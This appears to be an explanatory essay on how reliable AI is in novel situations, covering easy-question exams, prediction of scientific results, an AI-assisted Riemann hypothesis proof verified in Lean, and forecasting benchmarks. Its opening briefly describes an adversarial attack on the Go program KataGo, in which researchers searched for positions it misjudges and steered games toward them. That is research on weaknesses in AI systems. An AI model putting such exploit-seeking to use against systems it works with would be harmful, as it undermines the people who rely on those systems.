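KataGo's strong play gave no sign of the flaw. Professionals had studied with the program for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness. KataGo had excellent results against strong opponents, and it reported high confidence even in games it was losing to this flaw. A record of success measures performance only on the kinds of cases it contains, so even a near-perfect record is weak evidence about a kind that rarely appears in it.

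In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu recalls that he had tested several programs on ring-shaped groups a couple of years before and that they had great trouble with them. Specialists therefore knew that programs misjudged these groups in isolated positions, but nobody had turned this into a way of winning whole games.

The attack also required a deliberate search, in which Wang and colleagues used a great deal of computing power to find positions that KataGo misjudges. The attacker then steered every game towards those positions. Someone who plays KataGo without this preparation will almost certainly lose. The case is therefore strong evidence about situations in which an intelligent opponent can probe a system, such as fraud or war, and weaker evidence about accidents, where nobody is choosing the circumstances to exploit the system's weaknesses.

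A machine, rather than human common sense, found the weakness, and people then recognised it. That is still useful, because a person who understands a flaw can watch for it, but it doesn't show that people would have spotted the danger unaided.

Like the fixed models described earlier, KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so it can lose to the same trick 14 times. A human player would probably have become suspicious of rings after the second defeat. Language models can take in a warning during a task, and their simple mistakes have a different pattern.

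### Easy questions for language models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) introduced 544 questions that most people find easy, about a fifth of which are public. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The title plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

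The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, started from mistakes that people had posted on social media and wrote new questions of the same types. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, needed no special knowledge and would make a failure look absurd. At least one of five test models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote close variants, which gave the exam 136 families of four related questions.

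Kelly and colleagues distinguish a model's *ceiling*, which is what it can do at least once in several tries, from its *floor*, which is what it does every time across repeated tries and the variants in a family. Most tests measure the ceiling or the result of a single try.

The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. Their ceiling was 100 percent, but their floor averaged 85.8 percent. The gap between ceiling and floor was far wider for the weakest models. One of them solved nearly every family of questions at least once but fewer than one in five reliably.

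Small error rates account for much of such a gap. If a model is right 97 percent of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right 89 percent of the time, but 20 in a row only 54 percent of the time. That error rate may hardly matter for a single question, but it matters a great deal for an agent that must read 20 signs correctly to finish a job.

Asking the same question several times and taking the most common answer would remove many random slips, but not an error that the model makes consistently. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) measures a similar gap with reworded questions. Its "reliability gap" is the share of questions that a model gets right in at least one wording minus the share it gets right in all of them.

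*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest floor, 92.4 percent. The model with the perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 still sometimes misreads a picture that a child could describe.

### Common sense or eyesight?

Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of the wrong answers to misreading an image, though such mistakes look like a lack of common sense. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the main errors involved position, direction or a path through the picture (31 percent of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 percent).

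The figures imply that questions with pictures produced wrong answers at roughly twice the rate of those without. Pictures accompany 316 of the 544 questions, or 58 percent, which explains only part of the concentration of errors there. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text, which makes sense if the model misread the scene before it started to reason.

The exam hardly tests common sense about how the world works. Four of its 136 families concern everyday physics, such as gravity and the fact that hidden objects still exist, and two concern causes and hypothetical events. Thirteen test whether a model can follow strict instructions that go against its usual way of answering. Exam scores therefore measure careful looking and consistency more than the everyday understanding that people are supposed to bring to a new situation.

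Because the researchers built each family of questions from one that some model had failed, the exam can't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. Those failures came from models available in May and June 2026, so newer models may have weak points that the exam doesn't cover.

Misreading a scene is still a serious problem for an AI advisor in an unprecedented situation. A person who glances at a flooded road sees where the kerb is and which way the water is flowing. If the AI gets either of these wrong, good reasoning will not fix its recommendation. As with Professor Glotz's broken leg, the person has a fact that the machine lacks, this time because the machine misread the scene. Whether a reviewer would catch the error depends on whether she looks at the scene herself or only at the machine's answer.

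### Simple errors that people make

Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that a majority of people can complete, which is a much easier standard than being right every time. Someone counting mugs in dozens of similar pictures would also make occasional mistakes.

Human inconsistency in marking exams is well studied, and *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews more than a century of the research. In 1912 and 1913, Starch and Elliott found that teachers marking identical exam papers gave marks dozens of points apart. More recently, Messer and colleagues had 28 people grade programming work with the same marking guide. They hardly agreed with one another, and individuals were inconsistent even when regrading the same work. In one set of British medical exams, differences in how strict the examiners were changed about one in 25 pass-or-fail results.

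A fixed formula cannot make this error, because it always gives the same answers the same mark. This is one reason Meehl's formulas did so well against clinicians. A language model can make the error, as the gap between ceiling and floor shows. The evidence on marking therefore counts against relying on a single human judge, but it doesn't establish that a language model would be more consistent.

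Go allows a more direct comparison because people and programs face the same positions. FineArt, a program by the Chinese company Tencent, plays professionals online and gives them two stones at the start, a lead worth about 18 points. Morse estimates that it still wins about 90 percent of these games, so professionals must usually lose more than 18 points to it during a game. The games are casual, with a minute per move, and players might do better in a serious match.

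In Morse's view, the best professionals can calculate sequences of moves about as well as the programs but are worse at judging which of two good outcomes is slightly better. Professionals make this error on positions they have studied all their lives, and a strong program makes it far less often. A professional therefore loses a little on many moves, while a program loses almost nothing until a ring of stones appears and it loses the game.

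A 2026 match showed how knowing the opponent can help a person. Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start. He lost the first and won the other two, the last by 11.5 points. Morse thinks KataGo's settings made it less aggressive than it should have been. In the second game, KataGo chose a long, difficult opening sequence that should have confused a player working it out at the board, but Shin had already learned the right answers from KataGo and memorised them.

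## Unpublished experiments and open mathematical problems

Shin could memorise the right moves because KataGo had already worked them out. Nobody knows the result of an experiment that has not been run or the proof of an open mathematical problem, so both test whether a language model can do more than repeat what it has read.

### Guessing how a study ended

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. Neuroscientists on the team wrote a second version of each of 200 abstracts, keeping the background and methods but changing the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning "decreases" into "increases". The false version still had to make sense. The test-taker sees both versions and picks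 the real one, so guessing gives about 50 percent accuracy.

The models did not answer in words. Instead the researchers calculated each version's *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each word (or part of a word) of the text, given everything before it. A perplexity of 2 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice, and the gap between the two perplexities counted as its confidence.

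The 15 models averaged 81.4 percent and the 171 neuroscientists 63.4 percent. Counting only answers from the neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on the abstract in question raised the human average to 66.2 percent. Models with seven billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

The models' training data might have included the papers. To check, Luo and colleagues compared each abstract's perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the text is to a model, with how far a file-compression program could shrink it. If a text is hard to compress but very predictable to a model, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts did not. However, articles that were certainly in some models' training data gave much the same results as articles that were not. The check can therefore detect a text that appeared many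 times in the training data, but perhaps not one that appeared only once.

Two other checks are more convincing. The models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the earlier abstracts were more likely to have circulated as drafts. The team also trained a small model from scratch on neuroscience papers, leaving out preprints and the test abstracts, and that model still beat the human experts.

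### Many weak hints

Thousands of articles can bear on a single question in neuroscience. Each may be noisy or wrong and gives only a weak hint about how the next study will turn out, but combining them improves the prediction. If 101 independent hints are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 84 percent of the time. Real findings overlap, so the true gain is smaller, but a model that has learned from the whole literature can draw on far more hints than a specialist who has read a small part of it.

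Several results fit this explanation. The models did much worse when given only the sentences containing the result, without the background and methods. Extra training on neuroscience articles from 100 journals raised one model's accuracy by three percentage points. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text written backwards also did very well on BrainBench, so the skill doesn't depend on reading the way people do.

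Part of the models' lead may come from clues in the abstracts rather than skill at prediction. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and their account of the background may lean towards it. A model could pick up on that wording, but it wouldn't have that clue for an experiment that nobody has run.

People and models also found different abstracts difficult. The correlation in difficulty was only 0.15 between people and models, compared with 0.75 between one model and another. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (Yáñez, Luo and colleagues, 2025) made use of this difference by combining human and model judgments, each weighted by the judge's confidence. Adding a neuroscientist improved every team of models, but the improvement was no longer reliable without the confidence weights. The researchers deliberately chose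 models only slightly better than the people, since people can add little to a far better model.

*AI Forecasting*, by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a similar ability in social science. The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated how such samples would respond with and without each treatment, and the difference was its predicted effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, and the model equalled or beat human forecasters. Its accuracy stayed high for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data. As with BrainBench, the models tested are now old, so the results are dated evidence of what models can do.

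### Newer models and harder questions

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder kind of prediction than choosing between two finished versions. Its 405 questions cover experiments in physics, chemistry and biology from papers that appeared after March 2025. Test-takers read how the researchers set up an experiment and what they measured, then predict the result. Only 40 percent of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a written answer or a number within an acceptable range. Fifteen models without web access got between 14 and 26 percent right, and experts answering questions in their own specialities got about 20 percent.

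The experts were much better than the models at identifying which predictions to trust. Both rated how predictable each result was without running the experiment. The experts got about 5 percent right on the questions they rated least predictable and about 80 percent on those they rated most predictable, whereas the models got about 20 percent whatever rating they gave. The models' accuracy did rise with the experts' ratings of predictability. An expert could therefore tell a laboratory which of a model's predictions to rely on, even when she could not make a better one herself.

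That advantage may be smaller than it seems. The newest models in the test, from GPT-5.2's generation, had to state their confidence on a scale from one to five. On BrainBench, where Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from perplexity, more confident answers were more often right. A model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to its reliability even when its internal probabilities are a good guide.

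Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested much newer models in October, though without a human comparison. They gave five models a working machine-learning program, its score and a proposed edit to the code, and asked them to predict the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best. It correctly predicted the direction of the change in score for 82 percent of 269 edits, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49). GPT-6 Astra predicted the direction correctly for 76 percent. More reasoning helped the stronger models, whereas Luo and colleagues had suspected it would not help in neuroscience.

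All five models underestimated large changes, as any forecaster with incomplete information should. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model, Opus 5.5, predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations on average. If a forecaster makes the best possible use of what it knows, its average prediction for changes of a given size is R² times the actual change. With an R² of 0.49, such a forecaster would predict an improvement of about 1.0, so Opus 5.5's predictions were slightly too extreme.

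### Results that break the pattern

A predictor that relies on the regularities of a field should fail when a result contradicts them. BrainBench counts the less surprising of two abstracts as the model's choice, so if a real finding contradicts everything the model has learned, the model picks the false abstract.

An average score can hide such failures. Suppose one finding in ten overturns what the field expected. A model that got all of those wrong and 90 percent of the others right would still score 81 percent, about the same as the models' average. Luo and colleagues did not report separate scores for surprising and expected findings, so we can't tell whether this happened. Human experts might do no better on the surprising findings, since those are the ones that contradict what experts expect.

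*Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) comes closest to separating the two kinds. It uses perplexity to measure how surprising a piece of research is and links high perplexity to greater later influence. If that is right, a model that always predicts the least surprising outcome will tend to miss the most influential results. But the measure depends on language, so it may overlook discoveries whose novelty lies in the data or the method.

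In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), Wu, Lu and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 whether researchers would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug strengthens morphine's pain relief in mice without increasing its effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, because such a specific finding had a low base rate. Researchers reported the finding in December. The model also chose the wrong mechanism for the effect from four options.

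Overall, GPT-5.4 picked the right mechanism 79 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, but correctly predicted whether an advance would happen only 49 percent of the time. The second figure probably exaggerates its weakness, because the researchers built the questions from real advances and altered versions of them, so the low base rates that usually make "no" a good answer didn't apply. GPT-5.4 also did no better on advances from before its training data ended, which suggests that the questions were hard for reasons other than having to predict the future.

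Luo and colleagues warn that scientists may abandon a study because a model predicts it will fail, when the prediction reflects a mistake in the existing literature. The mistake could then persist because nobody would run the experiment that could correct it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 2024 Luo and colleagues thought that language models might help less in mathematics, which depends on deduction, than in fields with many noisy patterns. On 12 June 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reported that the best model had scored only six out of ten on previously unseen problems. Five months later, a mathematician and a language model proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics.

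Bernhard Riemann proposed his hypothesis about the zeta function in 1859. The function takes complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The hypothesis holds that, apart from a set of well-understood exceptions, every number at which the function equals zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a smooth estimate.

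In August, an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. It found a new way to show that at least 67.2 percent of these zeros lie on the line, TechSpot reported. According to Anthropic, Claude offered to write up its findings and recommended that a human number theorist check them. Two of the company's mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the work.

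On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann hypothesis. By his account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he started with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work towards a setting in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude supplied a key suggestion near the end. Alpöge had far more relevant experience than an ordinary user. When he and Claude settled another famous problem, the Jacobian conjecture, in July, Fortune (2026) noted that he had spent a decade using algorithms on that kind of problem. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told the magazine that the human part of such work may come down to knowing what to ask.

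Nobody knows how far Alpöge or Claude would have got alone. Claude's failure in August suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, though the model may also have improved by November. People might also have managed without AI. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that mathematicians are still working through a 900-page draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who wrote it without AI and had shown it to colleagues months earlier.

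The proof counts against Felin and Sako's claim that AI has no mechanism for going far beyond its training data. Claude can't have learned the proof from a text, because no text contained it. A model trained on mathematicians' writing may even be less bound by convention than they are. An article in Nature on another AI result quotes a comparison of that result to a new opening that people had missed because of "human aesthetics and convention".

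The rules of mathematics stayed the same, however, and most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. Of the four degrees of novelty, this case seems closest to a new combination of known things, on an enormous scale. This classification is provisional because nobody yet understands the proof, which consists of 17 million lines of computer code. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages.

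The date surprised people more than the conclusion did. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Williams also reports that superforecasters, people with a tested record of accurate forecasts, gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another million-dollar Millennium Prize problem by the end of the year.

### Answers that a computer can check

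Mathematicians could accept a proof that nobody understood because Alpöge had written it in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day on four grounds:

- The formal statement of the hypothesis was correct. It came from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted it.
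- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement.
- Several separately written programs accepted the whole proof.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that one of those programs finished in under 28 minutes.

*AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), published on the day of the announcement, explains that experts still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one mathematicians care about. The checking programs can also contain mistakes. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike this year in the number of bugs people found in these programs, as AI models became good at finding such flaws. Breitner responded by writing a checker with a formal proof of its correctness, and the community used it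 on Alpöge's code.

With a check like this, an AI advisor can be useful even if most of its ideas are wrong, because the bad ones are easily rejected. Experiments are a slower and more expensive check. Bansal and colleagues estimate that, relative to an average change, the one Opus 5.5 ranks highest would yield about 70 percent of the gain from the best available one. The model is therefore useful for deciding which experiments to run first, and their results show whether it was right.

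Most unprecedented decisions can't be checked this way. A doctor who treats a disease that nobody has described sees what happens to her patient, but not what would have happened with another treatment. If the patient recovers, the AI's advice may have been good, or the patient may have been lucky. She also has to decide how much to rely on the advice before she sees any result. The experts in Sehwag and colleagues' test were good at that kind of judgment, and the models were not. Finding a proof is a different skill, and Williams raises the possibility that it carries over poorly, so that a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

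## Forecasting one-off events

A country's next election will happen only once. No program can check a forecast of it in advance, the way Lean checked Alpöge's proof, but the forecast can be compared with the result. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because a candidate correctly given a 70 percent chance of winning still has a 30 percent chance of losing. Over several hundred questions, the luck mostly averages out. Since 2024, tournament organisers have scored forecasts on many questions to compare AI systems with the most accurate people they could find.

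A one-off event can have precedents. The US Federal Reserve's next decision on interest rates will happen only once, but the Fed has made such decisions for decades. Most tournament questions are also new instances of a known kind, one of the four degrees of novelty.

### Scoring a probability

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gives a government a 90 percent chance of falling this year and another gives it 60 percent. If the government falls, the first scores 0.01 and the second 0.16. If it survives the year, they score 0.81 and 0.36.

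| | Forecast of 90% | Forecast of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| The government falls | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| The government survives | (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The forecaster who says 90 percent gains 0.15 on her rival who says 60 percent if the government falls and loses 0.45 if it doesn't, so she has the better expected score only if the true chance is above 75 percent. If governments in this position fall nine times in ten, always saying 90 percent gives an average score of 0.09 and always saying 60 percent gives 0.18, where lower is better. If they fall six times in ten, the averages are 0.33 and 0.24. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, and statisticians call a score with this property *strictly proper*.

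Squared probabilities are hard to interpret, so in March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and runs the main benchmark in this field, switched to the Brier Index. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define it as:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

Perfect foresight gives an index of 100. Always saying 50 percent gives a Brier score of 0.25, whose square root is 0.5, and so an index of 50. The index is not a percentage of correct answers. Someone who says 51 percent for everything that happens and 49 percent for everything that doesn't is on the right side of 50 percent every time but still gets an index of only 51.

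A reader pointed out that the index is not strictly proper, although Kučinskas and colleagues had written that it was. On a single question, a forecaster who thinks an event is 60 percent likely can expect an index of 52 by forecasting 60 percent and 60 by forecasting 100 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute conceded the error and explained that it doesn't affect the ranking. The benchmark averages the Brier scores before taking the square root, so the index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score.

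### ForecastBench

The institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, tests people and machines on events that have not happened yet. Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from templates and public data such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are *market questions* from sites where people bet on or forecast events, including Polymarket and Metaculus. The institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill because they often require judgment about novel, one-off events.

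The human forecasts in the comparison come from 39 superforecasters who answered one round of questions on 21 July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent recalculation of the market scores. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had been settled. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* acknowledges that the newest models have answered none of the same questions.

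The institute adjusts for difficulty to compare forecasters who answered different questions. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative result means the forecaster beat the market. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market scored 0.1003, a difference of −0.0173. The benchmark then adds the market's average score over all the questions in the pool to this difference and converts the sum to the index.

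The superforecasters' published score fell by almost five points in four months, although their forecasts had not changed since 2024.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' margin over the market | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Market's average Brier score over the pool | 0.0562 | 0.0769 |
| Sum | 0.0389 | 0.0596 |
| Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The questions in the pool had become harder, so the market's average got worse and everyone's index fell too. Scores from different months are therefore not comparable, though scores from the same day are.

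### From a clear lead to likely parity

In April 2026 the superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* converts these figures to Brier scores of about 0.039 and 0.059 and concludes that the AI's error was about 50 percent larger than the superforecasters'. That percentage depends on how hard the questions are. With August's harder questions, the same gap of 0.02 would have made the AI's error about a third larger.

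In March, the Forecasting Research Institute's trend line put overall parity between AI and superforecasters in May 2027, with a wide margin of error. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were already statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast, and by August it led on those questions by 76.6 to 75.6.

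For each system, the institute calculated a *p-value*, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two sides were equally accurate. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for DeepMind's. Researchers usually treat a difference as real only if the p-value is below 0.05. A higher p-value doesn't prove that the two sides are equally accurate, because a small sample can hide a true difference. A modest human lead over the xAI and DeepMind systems remains quite plausible.

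The institute cautioned that it last asked superforecasters for predictions in 2024, and that the statistical link between those predictions and the present weakens with time. Rankings may also shift as more questions resolve, and the systems' margins of error overlap heavily, so the evidence fits parity better than AI superiority. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would allow a more direct comparison, but no results had been widely reported by early December.

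### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment sells forecasts by professional superforecasters to governments, charities and companies, so it could lose business if clients decide that a machine forecasts as well. Its *Not So Fast* appeared eight days after the institute's announcement. Readers can check much of it against published data.

ForecastBench gives each forecaster the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The institute that runs ForecastBench found that GPT-4.5 largely repeated this price. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of 122 matched them exactly. Good Judgment asks whether the top systems also largely repeat the price, but through a more complicated process.

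Dominus calculated that submitting the price shown would score about 70.9 on the index. Submitting the price on the due date, which no forecaster is given, would score about 72.3. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the price they saw, so most systems would have done better to copy it. The institute's simple baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, close to the 50 that anyone gets by always answering 50 percent.

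Copying can't fully explain Cassi's 76.6, which is well above both lines, but luck may have contributed. Among hundreds of entries, a few will beat the market by chance, and after correcting for this, Dominus found that none reliably beat it. Dominus argues that Cassi should be tested without the correction because the institute had singled it out beforehand, and Cassi passes that test. The argument is weak because the institute chose Cassi for its high score on largely the same questions. It works better for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark included from the start. They also passed the uncorrected test, and they too had seen the market price. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

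*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, further supports Good Judgment's position. Across 25 rounds, leading language models added almost no information to the market price, and newer and larger models did no better. In the one round with human forecasters, superforecasters added at least ten times as much. The paper covers language models on their own, so its findings apply less to a specialised system like Cassi's.

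The institute's examples of market questions included whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment objects that sports databases and climate records would settle these, so they are nothing like the novel geopolitical problems its clients bring. It is right about both examples, though neither side says how many such questions there were. Dominus found a related weakness: half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100 percent, so traders considered them almost settled and forecasting them took little judgment.

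This makes a win on market questions less impressive, but it doesn't obviously favor machines. When Dominus corrected for the different mix of settled and open questions the superforecasters had faced, their margin over the market changed only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, futures traders shifted towards expecting the Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates. Good Judgment says its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts because the Fed had given no signal that it would stop, and that they were right. The company argues that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves.

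The traders mistook a dramatic event for what Meehl called a broken leg, a rare fact that justifies overriding a formula. The superforecasters did well by sticking to the usual pattern, as a formula with no information about the bank would also have done. Their success is therefore good evidence of discipline but not of insight into something new. The company also chose this single success and gave no count of the times its superforecasters held steady and were wrong.

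There is some evidence that news can make AI forecasts worse. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) tested four older models on 150 questions, first without news and then with up to ten news snippets per question. One model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150 percent by the end of June 2025, but changed its answer after reading headlines that called such a rise likely. News improved accuracy on finance questions and reduced it on technology and entertainment questions, though each topic had only 25 questions, so a single answer changes a topic's accuracy by four percentage points.

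Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on Fed decisions since November 2024, in which an AI system matched the market. Before the September 2025 cut, the superforecasters held at 100 percent while the market stood in the low 90s and the AI briefly fell below 90. A forecast of 92 percent would score 0.0064 on the Brier scale, barely worse than the perfect 0 for a forecast of 100 percent. Had the Fed left rates alone, the superforecasters would have scored 1, the worst possible result. Only a long run of such decisions can show whether their certainty was justified. The test was also a *backtest*, in which a system "predicts" events that are already over. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily later information leaks into such tests. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 prominently returned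 the city's virology institute, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. The newspaper did take precautions against such leaks.

Good Judgment's remaining objections are that the human baseline has been frozen since 2024 and that its superforecasters worked largely alone. The frozen baseline could favour either side. If market prices have become more accurate since 2024, beating them by a given margin is harder now, which would put newer AI systems at a disadvantage. If people have become better forecasters, for instance by using AI for research, the old baseline understates their current ability. Good Judgment says that about eight superforecasters answered each question, without teamwork and with little chance to update, whereas even its basic commercial jobs use at least 16. It cites a randomised trial in which teams consistently beat individuals. If these objections explain the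 parity result, people who answer today's questions and can talk to one another should still be clearly ahead of AI.

### Fresh professionals at Metaculus

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs FutureEval tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions as a paid team of "Pros", people with excellent records on the platform. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring season. Ten Pros had three days for each of 99 questions on politics, business, science and other subjects, and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' answers.

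Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then combined each team's forecasts, mostly by taking the median. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the Pros is:

100 × ln(probability the bots gave to what happened ÷ probability the Pros gave to it)

If the Pros gave the actual outcome 80 percent and the bots gave it 72 percent, the bots score −10.5. An average score of zero means the teams did equally well. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) adds the latest season to the series.

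| Season | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82 percent as much probability as the Pros did. In summer 2026, they typically gave it 99.7 percent as much. If the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 93 percent of the time. The spring interval was also less than half as wide as the previous one, on a similar number of questions, so the two teams' forecasts had probably become much more similar.

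These results weaken the case that a frozen baseline and solitary work explain the parity on ForecastBench. When Good Judgment wrote its reply, it could still say that Metaculus's Pros had won every season by a large margin. Metaculus published the spring figures in September and the summer figures on 1 December.

Individual Pros did better than the team scores suggest. Nine of ten beat every bot in the spring, and four of ten did in the summer. The bot team's score also depends heavily on which bots are included. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, about the same as the best bots in 2024. The Pros outscored the bots on 64 percent of the spring questions, but the bots' wins were by larger margins.

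Part of Good Judgment's case still holds, because Metaculus's questions don't test how superforecasters patiently update their forecasts. The questions are about events a few months away at most, and each closes after three days. People might do better on questions that stay open longer, although a machine can also update its forecasts, as often as every hour.

### How a forecasting system works

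A language model has no information about events after its training unless it is given news, so forecasting systems run it within software that does the research. One spring question at Metaculus was whether OpenAI would file to list its shares by 15 March 2026. The steps below follow the institute's description of Cassi's system, with illustrative details for this question.

1. The system breaks the question into smaller ones. Has OpenAI hired banks? How long do companies usually take between the first reports of a listing and the filing?
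2. It writes search queries, collects recent documents and throws out those that are stale or irrelevant.
3. An *ensemble*, meaning several models, produces separate forecasts with reasons.
4. Another model examines the reasoning and settles on a final probability.

Metaculus runs much simpler bots for comparison. Each searches for news, follows a prompt of about 30 lines, forecasts five times and combines the answers. Each bot must state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, and one scenario each for yes and no. The prompt also includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly, a principle that Good Judgment's superforecasters followed after the bank failure.

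The harness has become more important. In mid-2025, one of these simple bots, running OpenAI's o3, came second out of 96. In spring 2026, the best of them came 18th out of 173, behind systems that did more elaborate research. The model still matters, since all eight models that Metaculus ran at two levels of reasoning effort scored better at the higher level.

Combining forecasts helps because separate errors partly cancel, but only when the forecasters are good. In spring, the best single bot scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Teams of 30 or more did clearly worse because weaker bots made the median less accurate.

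### Research in place of judgment

Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He has since changed his mind. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he still thinks AI's judgment is generally worse than people's, because models lack the feel for how things tend to go that people get from living, but he now thinks this matters less than he had believed.

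He argues that forecasters often use judgment in place of analysis they don't have time to do. A person who can't look up every comparable election relies on a sense of how such elections go, whereas a machine can look them up. He estimates that an AI does in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels.

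A system can forecast something that has never happened by using records of similar events. OpenAI had never filed to list its shares, but many other companies had, and their records give a base rate. Forecasting well requires choosing a suitable comparison group and adjusting for what is different about this case, and fast research makes it possible to try many groups. The method doesn't work when no comparison group exists, and it misleads when underlying conditions change, as does a person's sense of how things usually go.

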